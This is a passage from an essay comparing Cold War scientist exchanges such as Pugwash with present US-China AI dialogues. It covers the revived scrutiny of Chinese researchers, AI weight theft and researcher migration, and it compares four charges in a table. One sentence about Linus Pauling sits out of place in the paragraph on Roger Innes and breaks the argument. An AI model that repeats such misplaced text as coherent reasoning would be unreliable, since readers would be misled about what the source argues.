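Some lawyers think the China Initiative has returned under a different guise. Seth (2026) reported in June, in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, that immigration lawyers and activists accused the Trump administration of increasingly targeting Chinese researchers. According to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, the former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher said scrutiny had risen sharply but most investigations had not yet led to charges. Clay Zhu, a lawyer in California, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracted less attention.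 The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on economic espionage and Chinese influence the same week. Democrats warned that a sweeping approach could discriminate against Asian Americans.

The newer criminal cases involve younger people. UDN, drawing on reports in *Science* and the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, described four Chinese postdoctoral researchers whom the government had prosecuted and deported over biological materials. Prosecutors called a wheat fungus in one case a potential agroterrorism weapon, but plant scientists said the strain was already widespread in the United States. Officials said the cases were necessary to protect American agriculture and national security.

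Roger Innes, a biologist at Indiana University, gave expert testimony that the fungus was ordinary research material and publicly called the government's conduct political. In May 2026 unidentified officers sealed his laboratory. The university at first said the Department of Agriculture had requested this, but the department denied it. Linus Pauling, by contrast, knew which subcommittee he was dealing with. Innes believes the government was punishing him for speaking out. The dispute over who gave the order makes his suspicion understandable but does not prove it.

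### Companies, code and careers

The Corson panel's 1982 finding that little technology leaked through open science does not necessarily apply to AI. The panel dealt with science that researchers mostly intended to publish, while the leading AI models come from companies that keep many of their methods secret.

A finished AI model is also easier to copy than a Cold War missile. Someone who stole a missile's drawings still had to manufacture the missile. Developers store a model's weights, the parameters it learns in training, as computer files, and a thief who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware without knowing how to build it.

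A policy meeting is a more plausible place to learn about a training method than to steal a large model's weights, which contain far too many numbers to pass on in conversation. An expert might explain a training method to another in a few minutes, so a careless remark by a company researcher could be more useful than the general conversation about physics that worried critics of the exchange programs.

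The cases the Justice Department has publicized mostly involve routes other than scientist dialogues. Olsen's 2022 examples of Chinese technology theft were spying on companies and breaking into computer networks. In a March 2026 case, the alleged route was trade. Prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to divert servers containing advanced American AI technology to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That accusation has not been proven by the indictment, and investigators may find servers easier to trace than ideas.

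Knowledge also moves with people who change jobs. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists rarely worked in each other's countries except on visits that both governments had approved, but many Chinese AI researchers have studied or worked in the United States. Samson reports that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 by 2021, about six times the number of people who attended Pugwash in its first ten years. A researcher who returns to China after several years in an American laboratory probably takes back more knowledge than a visitor could pick up at a three-day meeting.

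Samson blames the Initiative for speeding up these departures. The figures begin eight years before the Initiative, so they cannot show how much of the increase it caused. Still, a policy meant to protect American technology may partly defeat its purpose if it drives researchers to China.

The critics' main fear has also changed. The 1961 Senate staff worried most about Soviet influence on American opinion and policy, while critics of AI talks worry more about theft and agreements that slow only the United States. The fear of one-sided delay is not entirely new, because the test halt that Soviet delegates demanded in spring 1958 would have set back the American program more than the Soviet one.

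### The four charges compared

| Charge | Cold War evidence | Present evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Party leaders approved Soviet delegates, who carried written instructions. Chinese officials selected, prepared and debriefed Zhou. | Chinese institutions control staff travel, and the authorities reportedly discourage AI specialists from visiting the United States. | Historians have read Cold War instructions. Nobody has published any for an AI delegation. |
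| Propaganda | Moscow planned to exploit Pugwash and obtained some favourable statements. Their effect in the West is uncertain. | MSS officers told American experts that China would rise peacefully. Joske and Ku disagree about the effect. | The MSS relied on private assurances about China's intentions more than on public statements. |
| Intelligence | A KGB informant attended Pugwash, but historians report no theft of secrets there. Long exchange visits carried more risk. | MSS officers posed as scholars and tried to compromise some of their contacts. Publicized technology cases mostly involve other routes. | Companies hold more of the secrets, and a thief can copy an entire model. |
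| Naivety | Many Americans knew that Soviet delegates had to follow their government's line. | American diplomats treated undercover MSS officers as ordinary sources. | Soviet delegates were openly loyal to their government. The MSS officers hid their employer and posed as reformers. |

Of the Cold War findings, those about state control apply best to China today. Americans should assume that a Chinese participant from a state institution had permission to come and will report on the meeting. Talking to such participants can still be useful, since Topchiev took Leo Szilard's proposal to Khrushchev and Zhou used an official trip to advise Pugwash. Zhou's preference for large scientific conferences may also still be sound, because a Chinese researcher can more easily justify a trip to present a paper than one to debate a disputed policy.

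American participants in Pugwash valued Soviet scientists who were close to the leadership, and the MSS exploited the same preference when it made the China Reform Forum look unusually well connected. A Soviet delegate usually defended his government's position, so his listeners knew what to discount. Ding's listeners would have found this harder, because he seemed to be confiding in them. A Chinese participant who criticizes the party in private is therefore not necessarily more reliable than one who repeats its line.

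Technical claims, such as the Shanghai AI Lab's test results, are easier to check than claims about intentions. A dialogue about testing methods is therefore less exposed to the kind of deception Joske describes than one about whether China wants to overtake the United States. But the technical dialogue may be more exposed to leaks, so organizers have to consider both risks when choosing topics.

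The evidence that Pugwash statements had little visible effect on the Western public is little reassurance now, because a few officials who misjudge China could matter more than a press release. The 1958 test ban campaign is a better guide. Before endorsing a joint proposal, participants can ask what each country would give up by accepting it at that moment, and whether either could break it unnoticed. A pause in AI development would need that scrutiny even if every scientist who supported it were sincere.

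The Corson panel's estimate of leakage does not apply to AI, and a new estimate would require evidence from AI companies and the intelligence agencies. The panel's view that long, hands-on visits are riskier than lectures probably still holds. By that standard, a short policy meeting should worry security officials less than a job in an AI company's research group, unless the participants know unusually valuable secrets.

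American investigators risk repeating the Cold War mistake of treating a person's associations as evidence of misconduct. The parallel with the China Initiative is not exact. A funding agency has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a scientist has a second, paid job abroad, while the Federation of American Scientists had only held meetings and published opinions. But in the 1950s people were suspected mainly for their politics, and now they can be suspected for their ancestry or birthplace, which they cannot change.

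American law offers a narrower test for covert influence. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains that the Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who try to influence American policy at the request or under the direction of a foreign government or other foreign principal, unless they are exempt. A scientist may therefore have to register for taking instructions from Beijing, but not for independently reaching the same conclusion. In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal enforcement to conduct resembling traditional espionage, though it has since signalled that it may pursue more cases.
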